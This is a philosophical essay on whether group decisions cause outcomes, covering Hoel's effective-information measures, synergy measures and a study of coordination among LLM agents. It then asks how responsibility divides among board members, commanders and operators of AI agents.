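Under the usual rule, 16 of the 32 lists lead to five yeses and 16 to five noes, so p̄ gives each result a probability of ½. Setting any list makes one result certain, which contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. The group-level description has two states, each of which leads to itself, so its EI is also 1 bit and the gain is zero.

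If closure takes four votes, only 6 of the 32 lists lead to five yeses. Each of these contributes log₂(32/6) ≈ 2.42 bits, because it produces an unusual result. The other 26 contribute log₂(32/26) ≈ 0.30 bits each. The average across all 32 lists is about 0.70 bits, but the group-level description still has 1 bit, a gain of 0.30 bits.

| Yes votes needed | Lists that close the plant | EI of the votes (bits) | EI of the decision (bits) | Gain (bits) |
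| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Four | 6 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Five | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The gain is largest under the unanimity rule, where the decision to close has a single realizer. It is zero under simple majority, where the decision has 16 realizers. It would still be zero under simple majority for a board of 101 members, which would have 2¹⁰⁰ ways of reaching each decision. So the gain does not indicate whether a decision is multiply realizable or whether its effects are realization-insensitive.

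The decision has higher effective information (EI) than the votes because the weights on the lists of votes change. When we choose among the 32 lists at random under the four-vote rule, the plant closes 6 times in 32. When we choose between the two decisions at random, it closes half the time, which amounts to giving each of the 6 closing lists a weight of 1/12 and each of the other 26 a weight of 1/52. If we use those weights in the member-level description, its EI also rises to 1 bit. If we keep the lists equally likely at both levels, the decision carries only 0.70 bits. Under any single set of weights, the decision can't carry more information than the votes, since the votes determine it.

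Hoel acknowledges that coarse descriptions "warp" the distribution of interventions, and regards this as what makes them useful. Claude Shannon showed that a noisy communication channel has a maximum capacity, which a sender reaches by using the right signals in the right proportions. Hoel thinks of a coarse description as a code that uses more of a system's causal capacity. He answers the objection that experimenters impose these proportions by saying that they may occur naturally. A board that closes plants at half its meetings would fit the equal weights fairly well, but the fit would depend on the board's history, and few boards close plants that often.

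### Ambiguity and the order of operations

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise two problems for this method. It can favour group-level variables with ambiguous manipulations, as total cholesterol has, and its results can depend on whether we merge states before or after skipping over intermediate times. An invented example shows both. Suppose a board is friendly, tense or broken down each month, and changes as follows:

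| This month | Friendly next month | Tense next month | Broken down next month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Tense | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Broken down | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The detailed description has an effective information of 0.73 bits. Merging "friendly" and "tense" into "working" raises this to 0.76, so the merged description is better by Hoel's criterion. But someone who gets a broken-down board working again may have made it friendly, with no risk of breaking down again next month, or tense, with a 20 per cent risk. Hoel's method averages these to 10 per cent, which is wrong for both.

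A working board with a 10 per cent monthly risk of breaking down has a 19 per cent chance of doing so by the second month. But if we calculate the two-month risks for friendly and tense boards separately, we get 8 and 28 per cent, which average to 18. The difference is small, but a real feature of the board shouldn't depend on the order in which we do the calculation.

Dewhurst (2020) argues in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that Hoel's measure supports only an *epistemic* kind of emergence, which concerns what investigators can learn. The example of the four-vote board supports his view. An experimenter who tests each decision equally often learns more per trial than one who tries lists of votes at random, because 26 of the 32 lists have the same result. The extra 0.30 bits are a good reason to design the experiment at the group level, but they don't give the decision an effect that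 the votes lack.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel has since written that "holes and flaws existed" in the original mathematics, in a post announcing a new version of the theory (Hoel's *Now published*). The new version, which Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, sets out, replaces EI with a score built from two quantities:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor, and specificity is 1 if all the system's states occur equally often as successors. If both are 1, each state leads to a different successor. The score is EI divided by log₂ n, the most bits a system with n states could carry.

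For the board under simple majority, the votes score 1/5 = 0.20 and the decision scores 1, a gain of 0.80. Under the old theory there was none. The whole gain comes from specificity, because the 32 lists of votes lead to only two results, so hardly any list is needed for the result it produces. This resembles List and Menzies's reason for denying that the exact list made a difference, but averaged over the whole system. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the particles in the room was not, since many other arrangements would have produced it.

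The revision deals well with Eberhardt and Lee's two problems. Hoel now discards any coarse description whose predictions differ from those of the detailed one over the next five steps. "Working board" fails at the first step, because it predicts a 10 per cent risk when the true risk is either 0 or 20 per cent. A coarse description that passes gives the same answer whether we merge states before or after skipping a month. However, few human groups would pass such a strict test.

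The revision addresses the weights less fully. Hoel still recommends equal weights at each level, but says that gains do not depend on them. For the board, the weights change the size of the gain but not whether there is one. Under the four-vote rule, the gain is 0.86 with equal weights at each level and 0.56 if the 32 lists stay equally likely at both levels. Hoel also offers a version that uses average sufficiency and necessity in place of determinism and specificity, which lowers the simple-majority board's gain from 0.80 to 0.48.

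The score also depends on irrelevant details. Suppose we also record whether each member is wearing a red or a blue tie, and everyone always wears blue to the next meeting. The detailed description now has 2¹⁰ states and scores 0.10. This raises the decision's gain to 0.90, although nothing about the decision has changed.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, reduce this problem by comparing every way of merging a system's states. A system with eight states has 4,140. They credit each description only with its gain over the best finer description beneath it. The board's decision then scores 0.42, with or without the ties. The best finer description scores 0.58 and divides the lists into three groups, for example by separating closures that the first member supported from those she opposed. This division is arbitrary but scores nearly three times as much as the votes themselves,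 which is a reason not to read these numbers as amounts of causal power.

Hoel thinks the revision also handles causal exclusion better. In the original theory the coarse description could exclude the detailed one, much as in downwards exclusion, but in the revised one both contribute. He accepts that coarse descriptions are fully reducible and claims only that their gains in the score are not. Kim could agree, because the votes could have produced the closure on their own even if the coarse description is more specific, so Dewhurst's criticism still stands.

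### Information that no member has alone

A second family of measures compares the group with its members taken separately. It uses *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information that several sources carry about a target into three kinds. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain them as follows:

- Redundant information is available from more than one source. Two directors who always vote alike tell us the same thing.
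- Unique information is available from one source only.
- Synergistic information is available only from the sources together. If a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, neither switch alone tells us anything about the light, but the two together settle it.

With two sources, the total information is the sum of the redundant part, a unique part for each source and the synergistic part. Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers must also define redundancy, and they use several competing definitions.

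In 2020 Fernando Rosas and colleagues used this decomposition to define a group-level feature as causally emergent if it carries unique information about the system's future that the individual parts do not. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, describe this as information that we cannot obtain from the parts *separately*. But a complete list of votes settles the board's decision, so the decision has no information that the members lack *jointly*. The exclusion argument compares the decision with the whole list of votes, so a positive result on this criterion does not affect that argument.

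The full criterion is hard to compute, so researchers often use a simpler one. Let V be the group-level feature and X₁, …, Xₙ the states of the members. The score is

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next)

where I is the number of bits that one variable carries about another. A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the members' separate predictions added together.

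If the board's 32 lists are equally likely under simple majority, the decision carries 1 bit of information about the next decision and each member's vote carries about 0.10 bits, so Ψ ≈ 0.48. The table compares this value with Hoel's two measures.

| Yes votes needed | Gain in EI (bits) | Gain in Hoel's revised score | Ψ (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Four | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
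| Five | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

EI and Ψ rank the three rules in opposite orders, so saying that the board shows causal emergence means little without naming the measure used.

Ψ also depends on what the members happen to do. These members adopt the board's decision after the first vote, so from then on they all agree. Suppose we observe many such boards from their second meeting, half united for closure and half against. Any one member's position predicts the next decision perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − 5 = −4 bits, even though the voting rule and the way members respond to the vote have not changed. Riedl and Rosas warn that redundancy can make this score negative even when synergy is present.

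A score calculated from observed data does not by itself show causation, because one thing can predict another without affecting it. Hoel's *a primer on causal emergence* gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which predict air conditioner sales in July. He objects to measures like Rosas's for this reason. EI avoids the problem by using interventions, but it then has to weight them, which is the source of its own problems.

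### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these tests to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the group's size and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all lower their guesses in the same way after "too high", the total falls too low, so they do better if some change their guesses and others don't.

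Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also had a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The group-level feature was the group's error, the total minus the target.

To check for spurious results, he compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle broke the link between an agent and its own guesses. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept their pattern but destroyed their alignment with the other agents' guesses. He also used a baseline with no synergy between agents.

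Ψ was above zero in all three conditions after correction for bias (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with plain instructions, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ with personas and 0.02 with the added instruction). A separate test of synergy between pairs of agents was also positive. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a significant Ψ at the 5 per cent level, no more than a well-calibrated test would give by chance. The combined result across groups was highly significant, so the evidence supports a slight tendency towards emergence in many groups rather than clear emergence in any one of them.

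The three conditions differed more in how the agents coordinated. Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's later error. They predicted it no better than chance with plain instructions or personas alone, but better than chance when agents were told to think about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). More groups given that instruction also had agents with distinct, stable roles. Yet three agents predicted no better than the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes this stability to alignment between pairs. The groups that look most like a unit therefore had the weakest evidence on Ψ, as we should expect, since Ψ penalizes redundancy.

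It is less clear that any of this helped. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though the combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl also estimated how much the added instruction improved performance by increasing synergy, but the effect just missed significance (p = 0.053). Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to coordinate. Riedl acknowledges that he used a single task and that such quantities are hard to estimate from short runs.

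Because he assigned the prompts at random, the experiment shows that prompts change how groups coordinate, but not that a group-level state caused anything. He claims no causal direction for Ψ beyond the order of events in time.

Two later studies are relevant to these results, though neither repeats the experiment. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares groups of language models with groups of humans in a coordination game with limited feedback, and reports that the models overreact, keep switching and adapt poorly from one game to the next. So a group can have measurable synergy and still coordinate badly. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) notes that Riedl told his agents about the group and asked them to help it reach the target, so their common aim came from their prompts and did not need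 to emerge from their interactions.

### From a score to a group attitude

We know from the rules of Riedl's game, not from Ψ, that the group's error affects its members. The program sends "too high" to every agent whenever the total exceeds the target, whichever agents guessed too much. Like the chair's email to the board, this feedback depends on a coarse fact about the members and leaves out the details. But the error is not a belief or an aim. It resembles an average announced after each round, and a market price could score just as well on Ψ.

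A low Ψ isn't evidence against a group attitude either. Riedl and Rosas point out that redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy is fragile because losing one part can destroy it. If all five members of a board share an aim, the board would keep that aim if any one of them left, but its Ψ would be low or negative because each member's view already predicts the group's. This measure may therefore be worst at detecting the group attitudes most likely to survive a change of members.

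A positive score is most useful for choosing what to test next. Suppose a group of agents keeps a shared plan in a common memory, and the plan predicts the group's behaviour better than the agents' separate states do. The plan might guide the agents or merely record what they were going to do anyway. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* adopts a similar distinction between a signal that carries information about its sender and one that also affects its receiver. An experimenter can test whether the plan guides the agents by changing it in the common memory, leaving their prompts and private memories alone, and checking whether the agents follow the new plan.

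## Whether group causation removes members' responsibility

Suppose the plant is the only maker of a medicine, and patients die after it closes, as every member of the board knew they would. The members might try to excuse themselves on the grounds that the board's decision caused the closure. Pettit credits a problem of this kind to the philosopher Anders Strand. On List and Menzies's account, the group's decision makes the difference to the harm and, by downwards exclusion, prevents its realizer, which consists of what the members did, from counting as a cause. So if people are responsible only for what they help to cause, nobody on the board is responsible for the deaths.

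### One vote and the whole list

The excuse fails because downwards exclusion rules out the realizer (the exact list of votes) as a cause, but not any one member's vote. Whether the plant would have stayed open without a given member's vote depends on the margin. After a three-to-two vote, each of the three supporters is *pivotal*, because the plant would have stayed open if she had voted no. Nobody is pivotal after a unanimous vote, and List (2019) points out in *Group Responsibility* that this can happen even if every member knowingly and wholeheartedly supported the decision.

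A unanimous board therefore seems to have an excuse that a divided board lacks, but the excuse does not depend on group causation. Suppose five strangers, each unaware of the others, each put a dose of poison in the same man's drink, and three doses are enough to kill him. None of them made a difference to whether he died, since the other four doses would have killed him anyway. The harm is overdetermined, but there is no group whose decision could exclude their individual acts as causes. Denying that groups cause things doesn't remove the excuse. Even if only the individual votes closed the plant, each member of a unanimous board can still say that it would have closed without her vote.

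Being pivotal is a poor test of blame. It would make three people responsible for the deaths after a narrow vote and nobody responsible after a unanimous one, so a member who feared blame would have a reason to recruit more support for the closure. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, rejects two principles that lead to results like this. The dilution principle makes a member's responsibility proportional to her causal contribution. The absolution principle removes her responsibility entirely if her contribution was unnecessary.

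Ludwig imagines ten men who beat another man to death, each striking equally hard and each blow necessary to kill him. If acting together diluted responsibility, each man would be responsible for a tenth of a death, and they could reduce their shares by inviting more people to join in. Ludwig concludes that each is as responsible as if he had killed the man alone. He thinks the same is true if some of the blows turn out to be unnecessary, so overdetermination does not excuse the men. He extends the argument to harms that people foresee but do not intend, as in the board's case.

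Ludwig's argument is convincing about the gang, although he leaves aside the roles and lines of authority that matter in a company. The argument also presupposes that each man contributed to the death. We need a test that distinguishes contributors from people who merely approved, and that test cannot be whether someone was pivotal.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for what a group does. They use a weaker test of causation called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An action passes this test, and so contributes to an outcome, if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome but would not suffice without the action.

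Given the rule and an obedient staff, any three yes votes are enough to close the plant, but no two are. So each yes vote is a necessary part of any set of three yes votes that includes it, no matter how many other members vote yes.

| Vote | Pivotal supporters | Sufficient trios that include a given supporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three to two | 3 | 1 |
| Four to one | 0 | 3 |
| Five to nil | 0 | 6 |

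The last column counts the ways of showing that her vote contributed, not how much it contributed. No such trio includes a vote against closure. The company's lawyer voted no on Monday, so her vote did not contribute to the closure, though she may have contributed by drafting the notice on Tuesday.

The NESS test also avoids Strand's problem, because a vote can be a necessary part of a sufficient set whether or not the board's decision is a cause as well.

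A person can contribute to an outcome without being to blame for it. For blame, Braham and van Hees also require *avoidance potential*, which makes precise the idea that we can reasonably demand that the person have acted otherwise. A member of the unanimous board could not have saved the plant, but she could have voted no, and then her vote would not have been in any of the sufficient sets. Whether we can reasonably demand that of her depends on what she knew and the consequences she would have faced for voting no.

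### Pettit's two effects

Pettit answers Strand by distinguishing two effects. The group makes the difference to whether someone does the deed, and the individual makes the difference to whether she does it herself. For example, if the lawyer had refused to draft the notice, the company would have hired another. The board's decision therefore settled that somebody would draft it, and the lawyer's choice settled that she would. Exclusion applies only to causes of the same effect, so the board's decision does not exclude the lawyer's choice as a cause.

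But the second effect may not be enough for blame. The patients die no matter who drafts the notice. A courier who takes it to the plant in a sealed envelope makes the same kind of difference, since he delivers it instead of another courier, but nobody would blame him for the deaths. The lawyer differs from him because she knows what the notice will do and could refuse to write it. So for people to be blamed for what they do with their own hands, they must at least know what it will do and be free to refuse.

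It is still more than a technicality. A hired killer may be right that his client would have found someone else, but we hold him responsible because he did the killing and could have refused, even if he could not have prevented the victim's death that day.

### The shootings at the Berlin Wall

In February 1989 a false rumour spread in East Berlin that border guards no longer had orders to shoot. Chris Gueffroy, who was 20, approached the fences and became the last person shot dead at the Berlin Wall. Three years later, courts convicted both soldiers and party leaders of manslaughter and murder. In *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups*, Himmelreich (2023) uses List and Menzies's two conditions for making a difference to try to explain how people at both ends of a chain of command can be responsible.

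In his simplified version, a commander called Anne orders her soldiers to shoot Collin, an innocent man. Collin passes Bert's post first, and Bert shoots him. If Bert had refused, another soldier would have fired. If Anne had refused, another commander, Ashley, would have given the order. Everyone in the chain is replaceable, so nobody seems to make a difference to Collin's death.

Himmelreich represents an outcome as a set of possible worlds, and calls a more detailed outcome *nested* in a less detailed one if the first set is a subset of the second. On this account, each person makes a difference to an outcome that fits her place in the hierarchy.

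| Outcome | Does Anne make a difference to it? | Does Bert? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone shoots Collin | No, because Ashley would have given the order | No, because another soldier would have fired |
| Someone shoots Collin on Anne's order | Yes | No, because another soldier would have obeyed her |
| Bert shoots Collin | No, because another soldier might have carried out her order | Yes |

Himmelreich relies on both of List and Menzies's conditions. Edward, the only knife sharpener in town, sharpens a knife for Giulia. He foresees that she might cut herself, and she does. She would not have cut herself if he had left the knife blunt. But sharpening it did not ensure the cut, so his action fails the first condition and Himmelreich does not hold him responsible. Anne's order meets that condition because it would have led to Collin's death even if circumstances had been slightly different.

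The account also suggests why commanders often bear more responsibility than soldiers. Anne controls whether anyone shoots Collin on her order, whereas Bert controls only whether he is the one to do it. In 1961 the Jerusalem court that sentenced Adolf Eichmann similarly held that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who uses the weapon. Himmelreich claims only that it sometimes does. If a mafia captain tells her associates to "get rid of" someone, and they torture him to death when they could have told him to leave town, she may be less responsible than they are. A commander may also know much less than her soldiers about what is happening.

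One difficulty is that nested outcomes are easy to find. Suppose a bystander whistles as Bert fires. "Someone shoots Collin while the bystander whistles" is nested in "someone shoots Collin", and the bystander controls whether it occurs but plays no part in the killing. Himmelreich can exclude this outcome because he assumes that two outcomes overlap only if one is nested in the other, and this one partly overlaps with "Bert shoots Collin". But he then needs a reason to classify possible worlds by who fires rather than who whistles. The natural reason is that the bullet came from Bert's gun, which is how he explains "by Bert". That is a fact about the process that killed Collin, and it comes close to the production that difference-making was supposed to replace.

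No such fact singles out one member of a unanimous board. The plant closed with each member's support, but we need something like the NESS test to show that her support contributed and the whistling did not. Himmelreich recognises that a board is a "horizontal" group, but he designed his account for people who give each other orders. He also notes that Braham and van Hees's test has trouble with conditional strategies such as "shoot if ordered to", as they acknowledge. To assign blame for the plant's closure, we might therefore use the NESS test for the five votes and Himmelreich's account for the staff who carry out the decision.

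Strand's problem does not arise for Anne's order and Bert's shot. The order comes before the shot and is not made up of it, so neither realizes the other. The same is true of the board's decision and the lawyer's notice.

### Can the group be in control as well?

List holds that an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has access to the information it needs to assess its choices, and has control over those choices. He understands control in terms of difference-making, so the board controls the closure if its intentional states make the difference to what the company does. According to *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), very few philosophers have examined in depth whether groups have the free will that many people think responsibility requires.

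In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, Szigeti objects to an earlier account of group control, on which a group's policy programs for its members' actions without causing them. He argues that responsibility depends on how an outcome came about, and that a non-causal program lets us predict an outcome but does not explain it. He concludes that groups must have causal control if they are responsible in the same sense as people.

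List's use of difference-making partly meets this demand. But Szigeti thinks causal control creates a further problem for people who believe in group responsibility, because they usually want to hold the group responsible without reducing its members' responsibility. If the group causally controls a member's action, it is hard to see how she controls it too.

Strand calls this the *combined control problem*. In a conference abstract collected in Lund University's *Social Complexes* (2013), he argues that standard versions of the problem misrepresent the causes, and he proposes a notion of *structural control* to explain how a group and its members can control the same action. The conflict can be avoided even without that notion. After a three-to-two vote, whether the plant closed was up to the board and also up to each supporter, given how the others voted. The two kinds of control exclude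 each other only if we assume that an outcome can't depend on both the group and its members.

Ludwig denies that groups are agents. On his *factor model*, any claim that a group is responsible must translate into claims about its members' responsibility, leaving no further responsibility for the group itself. Otherwise, he argues, blaming a group would put no moral pressure on anyone to change what the group does. This argument seems too quick. The fines and operating restrictions that List suggests for companies could lead members to change a company's procedures even if none of them had done anything wrong. Ludwig could reply that a fine works only through its effects on individuals, but that shows that penalising a group has to affect its members, not that they must share its guilt.

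### When nobody seems to blame

In 1987 a car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found the operating company extremely careless about safety, yet nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. List calls such a shortfall a *responsibility gap*. He accepts that wanting to fill a gap does not prove the company was fit to be blamed, because there may be some harms for which nobody is responsible. He suggests that governments should instead prevent such gaps by licensing powerful organisations for dangerous work only if their procedures make them fit to be held responsible.

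The discursive dilemma can also leave a gap in responsibility. In List's example, a court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract, which requires three claims to be true. The court uses the premise-based procedure, taking a majority vote on each claim and deriving the verdict from the results. Each judge rejects a different claim and accepts the other two, so every claim passes and the court finds the defendant liable, although all three judges think he is not. If the verdict seriously wrongs him, we cannot blame any judge for supporting it, because none did.

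Every judge could have changed the verdict by rejecting either of the claims she accepted, so the gap here is not due to a lack of individual causation. It may be due to a lack of fault, because each judge gave her honest opinion on each claim. *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) argues that members control a group's attitudes by voting strategically and are therefore responsible for them. A judge who foresaw the result could have prevented it by voting against a claim she believed. But showing that she had this control does not settle the moral question of whether she ought to have misreported her opinion.

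In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of it. They show that, in a large class of situations, a voting procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. Pettit accepts a kind of fragmentation in his answer to Strand, since he holds the group responsible for the deed being done and the individual responsible for doing it.

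### When the members are AI agents

In his 2021 article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares companies with AI systems. Both can be goal-directed agents that are not human, and both can do harm for which no human seems fully responsible. He tentatively suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to accept liability. This extends his licensing proposal for companies.

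The two problems combine if the board consists of five AI agents that vote unanimously to close the plant. Each agent's vote passes the NESS test just as a person's would, so the causal analysis does not change. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) applies both a causal condition and a knowledge condition to AI systems, and assumes that a system controls its action while it is running successfully. But List's conditions also require a responsible agent to be able to make moral judgments and be guided by them. If these agents cannot, none of them is to blame, however clearly its vote contributed to the closure.

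In a human group, a responsibility gap is usually the blame left over after we count each member's share, but the members of this group can't bear any blame. Ludwig's factor model then implies that the group isn't responsible either, because no member can bear its responsibility. On List's view, the group might still be fit for blame, because that depends on how the whole group works. Showing that it is would require evidence that the group makes moral judgments and acts on them, which a record of unanimous votes doesn't provide.

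Responsibility is often better sought among the people around the group. List distinguishes three roles that can make someone responsible for what a group does: carrying out its actions, authorising them and designing the organisation. Suppose an operator prompted all five agents to close any plant that lost money, and without that instruction they would have voted to keep this one open. No single agent could have changed the outcome by voting differently, but the operator could have changed it by leaving out the instruction. As agents become more alike, the outcome depends less on any one of them and more on the instructions they share.

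Himmelreich's account would put the operator roughly in Anne's position, though he says it does not cover power over how an organisation is set up, which is much of the power an operator has. Even if the operator made all the difference to the closure, she is not to blame for it unless she knew, or could have found out, that the prompt could lead to patients' deaths. List's alternative, transferring liability in advance, would at least ensure that someone compensates the patients' families, but agreeing to pay for a harm does not make a person blameworthy for it.
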